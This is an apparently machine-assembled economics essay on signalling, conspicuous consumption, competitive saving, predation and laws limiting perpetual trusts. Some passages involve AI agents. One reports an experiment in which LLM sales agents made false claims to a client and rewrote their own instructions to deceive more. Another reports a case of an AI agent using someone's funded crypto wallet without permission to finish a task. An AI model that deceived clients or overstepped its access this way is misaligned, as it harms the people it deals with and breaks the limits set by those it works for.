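In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers employers who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Employers can see fixed traits, such as age, and traits that applicants can change with money or effort, such as education, which Spence calls signals. Education can separate more productive workers from less productive ones only if the more productive find it cheaper or easier to get. Otherwise everyone would get the same amount, and employers would learn nothing from it.

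The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals in 1975, and Alan Grafen later gave it a mathematical form. The standard example is the peacock's tail. *Blatant Benevolence and Conspicuous Consumption* (Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues, 2007) explains that the tail takes so much energy to grow, and hinders the bird so much in other ways, that only a healthy, well-fed bird can support a fine one.

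The following adapts Spence's example to growing firms. Suppose clients pay before they can tell whether a firm is strong or weak. A firm that clients believe is strong earns 30% a year on its wealth, and any other firm earns 20%. Each year a firm can put on a display, such as a free public project. A display of size y costs a weak firm y% of its wealth and a strong firm half that, because the strong firm works more efficiently. Clients expect a strong firm's display to reach a certain size. Firms reinvest whatever is left, so a firm that puts on no display grows by 20% a year.

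| Size clients expect | Growth of a strong firm that displays | Growth of a weak firm that copies it | Who gains by displaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 22% | Both, so clients stop believing it |
| 12 | 24% | 18% | Only strong firms |
| 18 | 21% | 12% | Only strong firms |
| 22 | 19% | 8% | Neither |

Weak firms gain from copying the display only if its size is below 10, while strong firms gain from displaying at any size below 20. Only strong firms therefore gain from a display between 10 and 20, so a display of that size distinguishes them from weak firms.

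A strong firm that puts on a display of size 12 spends a fifth of its income on it and grows by 24% a year. If it reinvested everything, clients would take it for a weak firm and it would grow by only 20%. After 20 years, the firm that displays is about 1.9 times as rich as an equally able firm that never does. If displays count as spending, the reinvestment rate that produces the fastest growth is 0.8 for strong firms and 1 for weak ones.

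Spence found that signals of many different sizes can persist, because employers' expectations are self-confirming. A display of size 18 costs 50% more than one of size 12 but gives clients no more information. Strong firms may even be worse off than if nobody could signal. If half of all firms were strong and clients paid every firm the average, each would grow by 25%, more than a strong firm can grow with any credible display. But a strong firm can't return to that situation by cancelling its display, because clients would assume it is weak.

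The example also assumes that displays have to grow with the firm. If $6 million a year convinces clients whatever the firm's size, that is 20% of income for a firm that earns $30 million but 0.2% for one that earns $3 billion. The reinvestment rate that gives the fastest growth then rises back towards 1 as the firm grows, so signalling mainly affects firms that are still small.

### Luxuries and gifts

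The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1899 about conspicuous consumption, or buying things to show that one can afford them. *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* (Collins, 2013) describes a model by Gianni De Fraja that treats it like the peacock's tail. Rich men in the model consume so much that poorer men can't afford to copy them, so women can judge men's wealth by what they buy. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Hodrick and Bernheim, 1996) shows that luxury brands can sell at a higher price than budget brands even if they are no better. Buyers who want to advertise their wealth pay the higher price because a watch that anyone could afford wouldn't show that they are rich.

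Gifts can serve the same purpose. In the potlatches of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, chiefs competed to give away or burn their possessions, often going deep into debt. The chief who could bear the greatest loss had the highest rank. Griskevicius and colleagues suggest that public philanthropy similarly shows that donors are both rich and kind. This could explain why a venture capitalist might volunteer in public for a few hours instead of working those hours and donating the pay, which would be worth much more than the volunteering.

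In one experiment, 159 students looked at photographs of either attractive people or a street, then imagined how they would spend $5,000. Across four experiments, romantic thoughts made men more willing to spend on conspicuous luxuries but not on necessities, and made women more willing to help in public but not in private. The spending was hypothetical, and studies that try to influence choices with such cues have often failed to replicate.

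Even if people spend to impress, they may not get richer by it. A chief who borrows to burn blankets gains rank but loses wealth, and market selection acts on wealth. *Sexual selection, conspicuous consumption and economic growth* (2015) models men who work harder to pay for their displays. As these men become more common in the model, the whole economy grows faster. But they spread by having more children, which doesn't require their share of wealth to rise.

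Spending on display can also keep people poor. Moav and Neeman (2023) observe in *Saving Rates and Poverty* that poor families around the world spend a large part of their income on things that don't seem to relieve their poverty. In their model, people care about how rich others think they are. A surgeon's qualifications already suggest a high income, but someone without qualifications can suggest one only by buying things others can see. The poor therefore save a smaller share of their income than the rich, and may never escape poverty.

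### When competition for status raises saving

Competition for status can also have the opposite effect. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite 1990; final version 1992) models families who care about whom their sons marry. Brides differ in a quality that nobody can buy, and the richest son marries the most sought-after bride. Marriage here stands for anything that people hand out by rank instead of selling, such as a seat on a university's board.

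The simplest version of the model has two generations, and all families start with the same wealth. Suppose, for illustration, that utility is logarithmic, that parents care about their son's welfare as much as their own, and that the best match is worth as much to the son as multiplying his consumption by 2.7. If wealth had no effect on marriage, every family would save half its income. When wealthier sons get better matches, the family whose son gets the worst match still saves half, the family in the middle saves 81%, and the family whose son gets the best match saves 90%. The top son inherits 1.8 times as much as the bottom one, although their parents were equally rich. His parents are no happier than the others, because their sacrifice exactly offsets the value of the better match.

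When the contest for good marriages continues for many generations, no family's rank ever changes, yet almost all families save more than they would without the contest. In the long run, this extra saving fades away if extra consumption loses its value slowly. If it loses its value quickly, then for any two families, either the poorer one's saving rate approaches 100% or the ratio of the richer one's wealth to the poorer one's keeps growing. Families who want consumption and good marriages can therefore end up behaving almost like pure reinvestors.

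Cole and colleagues also describe an aristocratic society, in which sons inherit their father's rank and lose it if they marry outside it. Families there have the same preferences but save as if there were no contest. Status therefore raises saving only where wealth confers it. People must also be able to see how much wealth others have, which the paper assumes. If they can see only purchases, a family gains more status from a car than from a bank balance.

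China, where men of marriageable age outnumber women, provides good evidence of competitive saving. Household saving there rose from 16% of disposable income in 1990 to 30% in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, attribute about half of this rise to parents saving to improve their sons' chances of marrying. They compared otherwise similar families with a son across 122 rural counties and 70 cities, and found that those in places with a larger surplus of men saved more. Families with a daughter did not save less in those places, perhaps because a wife with her own money has more say in the marriage.

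Something else about those places might have raised both saving and the number of boys. Wei and Zhang therefore used local differences in the fines for breaking family-planning rules more than a decade earlier, which affected the sex ratio. With this method, the estimated effect on saving was larger.

Men could also have competed by buying flashy goods, which would have lowered saving. Wei and Zhang suggest that these goods may get a man more dates, but that marriage depends more on substantial wealth. But not all of the extra saving paid for new machines or buildings. In a follow-up paper, Wei and Zhang (2016) attribute nearly half of the rise in Chinese house prices to the shortage of women. They also find that families with sons in the regions with the greatest shortage were more likely to start businesses and take risky jobs.

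### Advertising as burned money

An advertisement costs the same whoever buys it, so Spence's condition doesn't hold. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that advertising can be a signal anyway, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a formal model of the idea in 1986. As Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarise the mechanism in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, makers of good products get more repeat sales, so they gain more from each customer that advertising brings in.

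Suppose a campaign attracts a million customers and the maker earns $2 on each sale. Customers who like the product buy it four more times, while those who don't never buy it again. The campaign is then worth $10 million to the maker of a good product but only $2 million to the maker of a bad one. If buyers can see that a firm spent between $2 million and $10 million, they can infer that its product is good, whether the firm bought an advertisement containing no information or burned the money in public.

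The inference fails if bad products are so cheap to make that first sales cover the cost of the campaign. In a model by Kihlstrom and Riordan, advertising can signal quality only if making a better product raises a firm's fixed costs but not the cost of each extra unit. Firms may also have better signals. In *Advertising and Limit Pricing* (Ramey, 1988), an established firm wants to convince a possible rival that its costs are low. It cuts its price and spends more on advertising that attracts customers, but spends nothing on pure waste.

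If the maker of the good product has a 50% chance of going bankrupt before its customers return, the campaign is worth only $6 million to it. Lai and Ng (2023) show that adding this risk to Milgrom and Roberts's model can either raise or lower advertising, because firms also adjust how they signal. They consider whether real advertising signals quality to be an open question, half a century after Nelson.

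### What counts as investment

A yacht that attracts clients serves the same purpose as an advertising campaign, though most people would call the yacht consumption and the campaign a business cost. If every purchase that raises growth counts as investment, the strong firm that spends a fifth of its income on displays has a reinvestment rate of 1, not 0.8. The claim that pure reinvestors grow fastest is then true by definition, so no evidence could refute it.

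Selection acts on the results of spending, whatever the motive, so looking at motives doesn't show which spending raises competitive strength. An owner who buys a yacht for fun may attract just as many clients as one who buys it to earn more. Similarly, Spence notes that people who get an education needn't think of themselves as signalling.

Testing the claim requires defining reinvestment before looking at who got rich. One possible rule counts a purchase as display if it would bring in nothing when nobody knew about it. A secret yacht attracts no clients and a secret gift earns no prestige, while a lathe in a locked workshop still makes parts. Under this rule, displays, luxuries and advertising count as spending rather than reinvestment, even if they bring in money. The claim is then that, among owners with similar wealth and similar businesses, those who spend less on displays and luxuries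 get richer faster. It would be false if owners who spend a tenth of their income this way regularly got richer faster than those who spend nothing.

Comparing owners who buy yachts with owners who don't would be a misleading test of whether such displays raise competitive strength, because success also gives owners the money to buy yachts. A better test would be to see what happens when a marketplace begins to publish audited results for every seller. If displays had helped by signalling ability, sellers who relied on them should then lose their advantage over equally able sellers who didn't.

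It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, even if some display helps a firm compete, selection works against spending more than it takes to convince people. In the worked example, a strong firm needs a display of size 12. If it puts on one of size 16 because its owner enjoys it, the firm grows by 22% instead of 24%. Signalling can therefore explain why a successful owner has a yacht, but it can't explain a second yacht that nobody sees.

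### When anyone can send the signal

A signal loses its value when it becomes easy for everyone to produce, as happened to job applications on the website Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications for coding jobs matched the job descriptions. Before AI could write applications, tailoring an application one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, a large amount when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job. Once language models were in common use, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish.

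*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened when an AI tool for writing cover letters arrived on a large online labour platform. The correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52%. Employers began to rely more on workers' job histories, which are harder to fake.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. But the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time on applications. In this market, signals that took effort to produce affected who got the work much more than they affected the combined gains.

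AI agents that sell services can also make claims while spending almost nothing. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile with its true abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, could see only what the agents claimed. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table gives averages for the six language models in the version where the instructions didn't mention deception.

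| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

The experiment by Ying and colleagues doesn't show that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy (one that rival strategies can't displace once it is common), although they conclude that it did. Each agent revised its instructions only once, and nobody tested whether honest agents could spread in a population of liars. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that these agents changed by rewriting their own instructions, not through selection in a population.

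False claims were common from the start, and their number rose by only about a tenth while the share of bids won rose sixfold. Much of the improvement probably came from other changes in how the agents presented themselves. When Ying and colleagues told agents to make honesty their goal, Gemini won every bid, although about 40% of its turns still contained deception. But strategies aimed at deception transferred better to new tasks. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen's deception-guided strategy won every bid, while its honesty-guided strategy won 67%.

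The arena did show what happens when a signal is free and has no consequences, because a weak bidder could claim any ability as easily as a strong one and no bidder had a reputation to lose. Spence developed his theory for people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. An AI agent that can start again under a new name is in much the same position.

### Tests, premiums and bonds

Strong firms would stop putting on displays if they could prove their ability more cheaply. In the worked example, the smallest credible display costs a strong firm about 5% of its wealth a year. If a trusted inspector charged 1% for a test, the firm would take the test and grow by 29%, and its reinvestment rate would rise to about 0.97.

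Even imperfect verification can replace some displays. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Some of the most able workers don't signal, and the best-informed employers hire them at a profit. Arithmetic is especially easy to check, and in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues fined wrong answers, agents became accurate without any displays.

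A test of ability can't show whether a seller will do good work once it has the client's money. Klein and Leffler (1981) show in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a high price can give the seller a reason to do so. Suppose a seller could gain $20,000 by cheating a client who pays it $3,000 a year more than the work costs. At 10% interest, that extra $3,000 a year is worth $30,000 today if it continues indefinitely, so a seller that expects to lose the client by cheating does better by staying honest.

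A new AI agent with no regular clients could instead post a bond, which it would lose if an audit found that it had lied. If a contract is worth $10,000 in profit and audits catch one lie in five, a bond of more than $50,000 makes lying unprofitable. An honest agent gets its bond back with interest, so the signal costs it almost nothing, provided that auditors don't mistake honest agents for liars. Bonds therefore favour pure reinvestors, who have more wealth to pledge than equally successful spenders, though an agent that starts with nothing can't post a bond.

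Owners could also use cheap verification to prove how rich they are, which would give them less reason to buy yachts. Competition for status would then reward saving, as it does in Cole and colleagues' model. The reinvestment rate that produces the fastest growth would move back towards 1, even if displays count as spending. But an owner who can prove its wealth to clients may also find it harder to hide that wealth from thieves.

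## Predation on those who accumulate

Predators get wealth by theft, extortion, fraud or seizure instead of producing it or trading for it. They can take what an owner has saved but not what it has already consumed, so an owner that saves more has more to lose. These losses slow the growth of savers' wealth, and people who expect them have less reason to save.

### When losses change who grows fastest

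A yearly loss rate h that is the same for all owners lowers everyone's growth rate equally, so it doesn't change who grows fastest. If everyone earned a 20% return and lost 18% a year, an owner who reinvested everything would grow by 2% a year, while one who reinvested 80% of returns (s = 0.8) would shrink by 2%.

Rich owners may attract more thieves, so the loss rate could rise with visible wealth. Suppose the loss rate depends only on visible wealth, and a pure reinvestor and a spender start out equally rich. If losses are gradual, the spender can't overtake, because if the two were ever level, they would lose at the same rate and the reinvestor would pull ahead again. Gradual losses can cap a reinvestor's share, but an owner still gets richest by reinvesting everything. Sudden losses can put the spender ahead. If raiders wait until somebody has $1 billion and then take nine tenths of it,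 the reinvestor reaches that mark first and drops to $100 million, which is less than a spender with $500 million.

The fastest-growing rate falls below 1 if spending keeps predators away. Imagine a merchant in a lawless port who earns 20% a year on his wealth and loses 9% of it to thieves. He can reduce the loss by giving feasts for his neighbours, who keep watch in return. If the feasts cost x% of his wealth a year, he loses 9 / (1 + x) percent, and his wealth grows by

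20 − x − 9 / (1 + x)

percent a year.

| Cost of feasts, share of wealth | Reinvestment rate | Loss to thieves | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 9% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 3% | 15% |
| 4% | 0.8 | 1.8% | 14.2% |
| 8% | 0.6 | 1% | 11% |

The merchant does best with a reinvestment rate of 0.9, where the last dollar he spends on feasts prevents one dollar of theft. In a safer port, where an unprotected merchant loses 1% a year or less to theft, feasts never pay for themselves and the best rate is 1.

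If he spent the same money on guards, most people would call it a business cost, and his reinvestment rate would count as 1. Repairs and displays raise the same problem of definition. However it is classified, protection is a cost of holding wealth, and most luxuries don't provide it. A yacht may even attract thieves, so a discreet reinvestor could lose less than a flashy spender.

### The farmer and the sheriff

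*Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which caring about the future makes people easier to extort. Farmers produce wheat, and sheriffs can demand some of it. Everyone starts a round with one bushel, and players meet at random.

When a farmer meets a sheriff, the sheriff first puts some of their own wheat into weapons and demands a payment. The farmer decides how much to sow and whether to pay. In the second period, the farmer harvests and hands over any payment. In the third, the sheriff punishes a farmer who didn't pay.

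A farmer who sows k bushels harvests A·k^α, where A measures productivity and α is between 0 and 1, so returns diminish. A sheriff who spends m bushels on weapons can do damage worth A·B·m^α. The factor B is greater than 1 because destroying wheat is easier than growing it.

Punishment comes one period after payment, so the farmer's patience matters. Let δ be the weight a farmer gives to the next period relative to the current one. The farmer pays only if the demand is no larger than

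δ · A · B · m^α

A patient farmer, with δ = 1, will pay up to the full value of the damage, while a farmer with δ = 0.25 will pay at most a quarter of it. The sheriff can see δ in advance, and so demands less from an impatient farmer and buys fewer weapons.

The following numbers are illustrative and assume α = 1/3, A = 1.5, B = 2 and a patient sheriff. Meeting a sheriff also adds 2 bushels to the farmer's harvest, because landlords and rulers often provide benefits such as protection or better land.

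| Bushels | Patient farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient farmer (δ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat sown | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Harvest without a sheriff | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Net gain from sowing | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Sheriff's spending on weapons | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Sheriff's demand | 3.00 | 0.38 |

The patient farmer gains 0.22 bushels more from sowing each round, but loses 2.63 bushels more each time a sheriff appears. Patience is therefore a disadvantage if a farmer meets a sheriff in more than about 8.4% of rounds.

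In the model, types that get more wheat become more common. Sheriffs always evolve towards greater patience, because patient sheriffs invest more in weapons and extort more. The share of farmers who are impatient grows when sheriffs are common and shrinks when they are rare. Levine and colleagues prove that if punishment is effective enough compared with farming, for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a range of gains from meeting a sheriff at which the population settles into a stable mix that includes impatient farmers. With the numbers above, sheriffs end up as 8.4% of the population, and about three quarters of farmers are impatient.

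They also use an approximation to study a population with every degree of patience. If the gain from a meeting is large enough, farmers settle at one intermediate level of patience. More effective punishment lowers that level.

The result requires sheriffs to know how patient each farmer is. A patient farmer chooses whatever yields the most wheat, so if sheriffs demanded the same amount from everyone, impatient farmers could never do better than patient ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (2011), suggests how sheriffs might learn this. Children inherit their parents' patience, and people learn how a farmer behaved after the farmer dies. A reckless parent therefore protects their children from large demands without meaning to. A patient farmer might want to fake impatience, but building a false reputation takes patience, and in this version people learn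 of the farmer's behavior too late for the farmer to benefit. By contrast, everyone can see that an endowment is patient if its charter promises to preserve its capital forever.

The game is limited as evidence against pure reinvestors because it counts all the wheat a farmer gets as success, including what the farmer eats before sowing, whereas market selection acts on wealth. At the stable mix in the example, a patient farmer has an average of 0.98 bushels left after the harvest and any payment, and an impatient farmer has 0.67. Impatient farmers would have more left than patient ones only if farmers met sheriffs in over 20% of rounds.

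A patient farmer could also gain the advantage of an impatient one by making a believable commitment never to pay. A sheriff who knew of it would buy no weapons, and the farmer could still sow as much as other patient farmers. Levine and colleagues leave such farmers out of the model, and note that under a theorem by other economists, outcomes should be efficient when every possible preference is present. An AI agent might make such a commitment by publishing code that can't pay a ransom. This would deter extortion, but it wouldn't stop a thief who takes the money directly.

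### Fighting over what others produce

In the farmer-sheriff game, only sheriffs buy weapons, but in other models everyone can divide their resources between producing and fighting. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (2025), each side's share of the prize equals its share of total spending on weapons.

Suppose a rich owner has 70 units of resources and a poor one has 30. Whatever they don't spend on weapons becomes output, and they fight over all of that output. Each does best by spending 25 on weapons, so together they produce 50 and each gets 25. The poor owner puts 83% of its resources into weapons, while the rich one puts in 36%. If the rich owner had saved another 20 beforehand, each would spend 30 on weapons and get 30 in output, so the poor owner would receive half of the gain from that saving.

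Hirshleifer (1991) explains in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders have more to gain from fighting relative to producing, so they fight harder and often improve their relative position. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough that a modest advantage in weapons wins most of the prize. Predation can therefore limit a reinvestor's share, but a technology that made fights more decisive could remove that limit.

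*Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) models two families, a potential predator and its prey, over many generations. Each generation divides its inheritance between consumption, productive capital and either weapons or fortifications. While the predators are relatively poor, the prey family tolerates some theft. Over the generations, its property becomes less secure and its capital grows more slowly, while the predators catch up. Eventually the prey family builds enough fortifications to deter the predators completely, but these are so expensive that it accumulates capital even more slowly than when it tolerated theft. A low crime rate is therefore poor evidence that predation does little to slow accumulation.

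Higher returns don't necessarily help accumulators either. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) models a country with weak laws where several powerful groups can all take from the same shared capital. Suppose there are two groups, the shared capital earns 20% a year, and money that a group has moved to safety earns 12%. Each group leaves money in the shared capital only if that capital would grow by at least 12% after the other group's takings. In equilibrium, each group takes 8% a year, and the shared capital grows by 4%. If the return rises by 2 points to 22%, each group takes 10%, so their combined takings rise by 4 points and growth falls to 2%.

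With five groups instead of two, the stock grows by 10% at a return of 20%. Each group takes much less, because it has to allow for the takings of four others. This fits Lane and Tornell's finding that spreading power more widely leads to faster growth. In an earlier paper, Tornell and Lane used similar reasoning to explain why countries can receive a large windfall and grow no faster afterwards. A higher return always brings the takeover forward under pure reinvestment, but it may delay the takeover where owners can't keep others away from their capital.

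The best evidence that predation reduces investment comes from places where predation suddenly increased. Skaperdas and Vaidya report a study of Apulia and Basilicata, two regions in southern Italy where mafia activity intensified. Between 1975 and 2007, output per person was 16% lower than in a comparison group built from similar regions, because private investment had shrunk. The study shows that predation slows accumulation, but because it covers everyone in those regions, it doesn't show whether thrifty owners lost more than others. In the model in *Predator or prey?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2003), extortion also lowers business profits and distorts investment.

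### Bandits who settle down

Governments have been the most powerful predators in history. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson distinguished between roving and stationary bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody has a reason to produce or save. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out takes only part of people's income each year, because people produce more if they keep the rest.

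Olson got the idea from reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed heavily, but he also defeated a roving bandit known as White Wolf, and most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. By this reasoning, a pure reinvestor would be especially valuable to the ruler, because its taxable wealth grows fastest.

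The protection lasts only while the ruler expects to stay in power for a long time. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays $8 million a year in tax. A ruler who expects to hold power for twenty years can collect $160 million, before interest, by leaving it alone. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only $40 million and would gain more by seizing it. A patient owner can therefore lose its fortune to one impatient ruler, as many monasteries did.

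Olson argued that only secure democracies protect property across generations, because their courts can overrule the government. People there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, and capital flows in from dictatorships even though the returns are modest. Accepting lower returns for security is sensible for a pure reinvestor, since a 15% return with a 1% yearly loss gives growth of 14%, while a 20% return with a 9% loss gives 11%.

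The economics blog Marginal Revolution objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that the theory treats rulers as profit maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. A ruler who wants to remake society may destroy wealth he could have taxed for decades. So owners can't rely on a ruler's self-interest to protect their wealth, even if the ruler seems likely to stay.

### Buying protection and power

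Large accumulators can afford defences that small ones can't. A square estate with four times the area needs only twice the length of wall. If a good security team costs $5 million a year, it takes 5% of a $100 million fortune but only 0.05% of a $10 billion one. When defence has such economies of scale, the loss rate falls as wealth rises.

But large fortunes also attract stronger attackers. In one of Skaperdas and Vaidya's models, two equal groups compete for land that produces oil for the world market. Each spends a quarter of the value of the contested oil on weapons, so together they use up half its value, however large it is. Secure property rights reduce this cost by leaving less to fight over. Countries also pay for security in peacetime. World military spending was about 2.3% of global output in 2023.

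Owners can also pay potential predators not to steal. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe work by Herschel Grossman showing that property owners may favour a tax that subsidises wages, since workers who earn more have less reason to steal. If theft costs the owners 10 and a subsidy of 6 would end it, the subsidy leaves them 4 better off. Their reinvestment rate falls if the subsidy counts as spending, but their wealth grows faster.

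In conflicts fought through lawyers and lobbyists, money can buy long-term assets, such as think tanks, as well as staff for a particular dispute. Skaperdas and Vaidya add that regulators sometimes come to share the worldview of the companies they regulate, and expect this to matter even more in AI regulation. A big accumulator can use such influence to protect its property or to take someone else's. Olson calculated that a lobby representing 1% of a country's income gains from redistribution to itself as long as society loses less than a hundred times what the lobby receives.

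Pure reinvestors can therefore become predators. An owner that wants only to grow will buy weapons or favourable laws if they earn more than machines, and its reinvestment rate is by definition still 1. The sheriffs who evolve towards patience are accumulators of this kind. Levine and colleagues point out that society would be better off with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs, because sheriffs' spending on weapons is wasted, but selection in their model makes farmers less patient and sheriffs more patient.

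### Theft in digital markets

Cryptocurrency shows how predation can grow when wealth is easy to move. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts losses from hacks at $8.74 billion by early November, up from $2.51 billion in 2025. *Hackers Stole a Record $9.2 Billion of Crypto This Year* (Daodu, 2026) gives a higher total for almost the same date, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both report a very large increase.

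The share of wealth stolen matters more to accumulators than the total stolen. If people held $2 trillion of cryptocurrency, for example, thefts of $8.74 billion would take about 0.4% of it. A loss that small would hardly slow a pure reinvestor if it were spread evenly across owners. But hacks are often concentrated, and a single hack can ruin an owner.

Violence remains a small part of the total. In *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses*, Muncaster (2026) cites a figure from the analysis company Chainalysis that physical attacks on holders had cost about $30 million by early August. Chainalysis's *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* describes an increasingly professional trade, in which specialised networks launder money for other criminals. Thieves who can buy such services don't need to build their own, which probably makes theft cheaper.

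These totals cover cryptocurrency as a whole and don't show how much thieves took from wallets run by AI agents. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a recent case in which an AI agent took the funds. The agent, a research model, was updating a trading app in June and couldn't get free tokens to test it, so it used somebody's funded wallet without permission. The tokens were for a test network and had little real value, so the case is better evidence of what an agent may do to finish a task than of the scale of the losses.

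Defenders use AI too. Chainalysis, for example, sells AI tools for preventing fraud and tracing funds. Such tools could change which owners grow fastest if large owners get better protection for each dollar they hold. Small owners would then lose a larger share of their wealth, even if they reinvested just as much.

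## Legal limits on funds that accumulate forever

Most family fortunes eventually pass to someone who would rather spend them. A permanent institution can avoid this because it can own land for centuries under the same rules. Monasteries, Islamic endowments, colleges and trusts have tried to preserve wealth this way, and their history is the closest thing to a test of whether owners that outlive everyone else end up owning everything. None of them has, either because governments stopped them or because they failed to grow even without government interference.

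### Monasteries and waqfs

Medieval landowners gave land to monasteries in return for prayers for their souls. Church law made the land hard to sell, and a monastery had no heirs to divide it among, so its estates grew with each gift. Estimates of the church's share of English land before the Reformation range from about a fifth to a third.

A feudal lord lost money whenever a tenant gave land to a monastery. Lords collected a payment when a tenant died, ran the estate while the heir was a child, and got the land back if there was no heir. A monastery never died, so the lord no longer got any of these benefits. Lawyers called this kind of ownership mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned transfers of land into mortmain and let the lord seize any land given illegally. But the Crown sold licences that exempted gifts from the ban, so in practice the statute worked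 much like a tax on them. It may have slowed the church's growth, but it didn't affect the estates the church already held.

Henry VIII took those estates. A survey in 1535 put the monasteries' combined income at well over £100,000 a year, comparable to the Crown's ordinary revenue. Between 1536 and 1540 he closed about 800 religious houses, and the Crown soon sold much of their land. Their wealth was one reason he closed them, and his break with the Pope was another. The non-monastic colleges of Oxford and Cambridge were also rich but kept their land.

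English monasteries grew mainly through gifts and spent most of their income. Chinese Buddhist monasteries came closer to compounding, because they also ran mills and lent money and grain at interest. One temple in the capital lent out donations through a fund called the Inexhaustible Treasury, until the emperor closed the fund in 713. Monks and much temple property escaped taxes, so the state lost revenue as the monasteries grew. In 845 the Tang emperor Wuzong, who was a Daoist and needed money, ordered nearly all of them to close. By the court's count, officials destroyed 4,600 monasteries and 40,000 smaller temples, made 260,500 monks and nuns return to lay life and pay taxes, and seized large tracts of good farmland. Wuzong died the next year and his successor let monasteries reopen, but they had lost much of their wealth.

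In the Islamic world, the founder of a waqf permanently dedicated a property, such as a farm or a row of shops, to a purpose. The purpose could be a school, a hospital or the support of the founder's own descendants. Nobody could normally sell the property, and rulers were reluctant to seize something dedicated to God, so a waqf also protected a family's wealth. By common estimates, waqfs held about half of Algeria's farmland in the mid-nineteenth century and an eighth of Egypt's in the early twentieth. Some rulers nevertheless took over many waqfs, including the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II in the fifteenth century and, in the nineteenth, Muhammad Ali in Egypt and the French in Algeria.

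Waqfs are better evidence about permanence than about accumulation. Their losses show that a promise of perpetual ownership depends on the government that enforces it. But a typical waqf spent its income on its purpose, apart from repairs, so its reinvestment rate was close to zero, and we can't tell from waqfs how large one would have become if it had reinvested everything.

### The Thellusson will

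Peter Thellusson, a merchant banker from Geneva, wanted his fortune to grow after his death. He had moved to London in 1760 and made money from trade, insurance and loans, much of it connected with Caribbean slavery, as Seymour and Haggerty (2010) document in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)*. When he died in 1797, his widow and six children received fairly small legacies. The remaining £600,000 or so went to trustees, who had to use the income to buy more land. They had to continue for as long as any son, grandson or great-grandchild covered by the will who had been born or conceived before he died was still alive, a group that turned out to number nine. The eldest male descendants of his three sons would then divide the estate.

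The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) quotes the estimate that caused the alarm. The fund would grow to more than £19 million if it earned 5% and the last of the nine lived another 70 years. The arithmetic is right if interest compounds twice a year. In 1790 the government had borrowed £500,000 from the Bank of England, so a private fund of £19 million looked like a danger to the state.

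The family went to court within nine months and lost. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, thought the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but found nothing illegal in it. English law let owners accumulate income for as long as it let them postpone the transfer of the property itself. He then took a bill to Parliament, which became the Accumulations Act 1800. From then on, a donor could direct trustees to accumulate income for only one of four periods:

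- the donor's own life;
- 21 years after the donor's death;
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb when the donor died;
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income if they were an adult.

If a will ordered income to be accumulated beyond the permitted period, the income from the extra time went to whoever would have received it without that instruction. The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own will, which the House of Lords upheld in 1805, so his fund is an example of a large accumulation that the law allowed to continue for its full term.

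The last of the nine died in 1856. According to an account quoted by the Scottish Law Commission, the estate was worth little more than half a million pounds in 1859, less than at the start. That figure may be too low. Seymour and Haggerty report that the trustees had bought 22,500 acres for £734,000 by 1834, and that one of the two final heirs received estates yielding £16,000 to £17,000 a year. Valued at 30 times yearly income, a common method for land, his half would be worth about £500,000, so the total may have been nearer £1 million.

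A rough calculation shows that legal costs explain only a small part of the shortfall, although writers have blamed the lawyers. The litigation lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost roughly £150,000. Each row of the calculation starts with £600,000, compounded twice a year.

| Assumption | Final value |
|---|---|
| 5% for 70 years, as people feared | £19.0 million |
| 5% for 59 years, the trust's actual life | £11.1 million |
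| 3.3% for 59 years | £4.2 million |
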